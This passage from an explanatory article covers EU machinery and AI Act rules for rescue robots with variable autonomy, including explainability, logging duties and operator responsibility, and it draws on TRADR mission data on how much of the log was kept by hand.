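- **Explaining.** Where relevant, machines that have varying levels of autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve by itself must communicate what they are going to do and why.

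For autonomous mobile machines, a supervisor must also be able to receive information remotely, according to HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment.

The EU's AI Act no longer applies its high-risk requirements directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

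The EU's rules for high-risk AI will probably affect few rescue robots. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade explains in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) that AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category subject to third-party assessment. A safety component protects people or property, or could endanger health and safety if it failed. Software that only automates work or assists the user doesn't count. A system that keeps the robot from running over a trapped person could therefore qualify, while automatic flippers that only reduce the operator's workload probably would not. The department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

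Software that monitors the operator may face stricter rules than software that drives the robot. The European Union's AI Act bans using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also treats emotion recognition as high-risk, and the requirements for such systems are due to apply from 2 December 2027. A crew that wants its robot to respond to an operator's mood should get legal advice first.

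### Logs and responsibility

For machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy, the Machinery Regulation requires data on the software's safety-related decisions to be kept for one year. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Both kinds of record serve only to prove to the authorities that the machine complies, so a crew that wants to learn from its missions needs to keep its own log.

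Chiou and colleagues cite an argument that variable autonomy supports accountability because its designers must decide which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, how, why and when. The same questions make a good template for a log of these changes. Software can record nearly all of the answers, but not an operator's reason for taking over, so someone should ask the operator soon after the mission.

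Operators shouldn't have to keep the log during the mission. In two TRADR missions that researchers later analysed, the team had entered only 23% and 56% of its tasks and updates by hand. The researchers estimate that their software would have recorded 73% and 88% correctly if its triggers had worked. The firefighters said automatic entries would save them work, but worried that mistakes could cause dangerous confusion. A wrong entry does less harm if the crew reads it the next day than if the crew relies on it during the search.

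Neither the log nor the machinery rules settles who is to blame if a robot drives past a victim while steering itself. The rules mainly bind manufacturers, but HMS Networks warns that users who combine machines in a way that creates new or greater hazards take on the manufacturer's duties for the whole system. A fire brigade that adds its own self-driving equipment to a robot should check whether this applies before using the robot.

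Before the mission, the crew should know who approved each function delegated to the robot and who can stop it. At KHG, the head of operation would naturally approve them. The operator can fairly be held responsible for watching the robot and stepping in, but only as far as the design allows. If the takeover drills show that operators need 20 seconds to notice a problem and regain control, the crew shouldn't blame an operator for what the robot did in the first five seconds of a problem.
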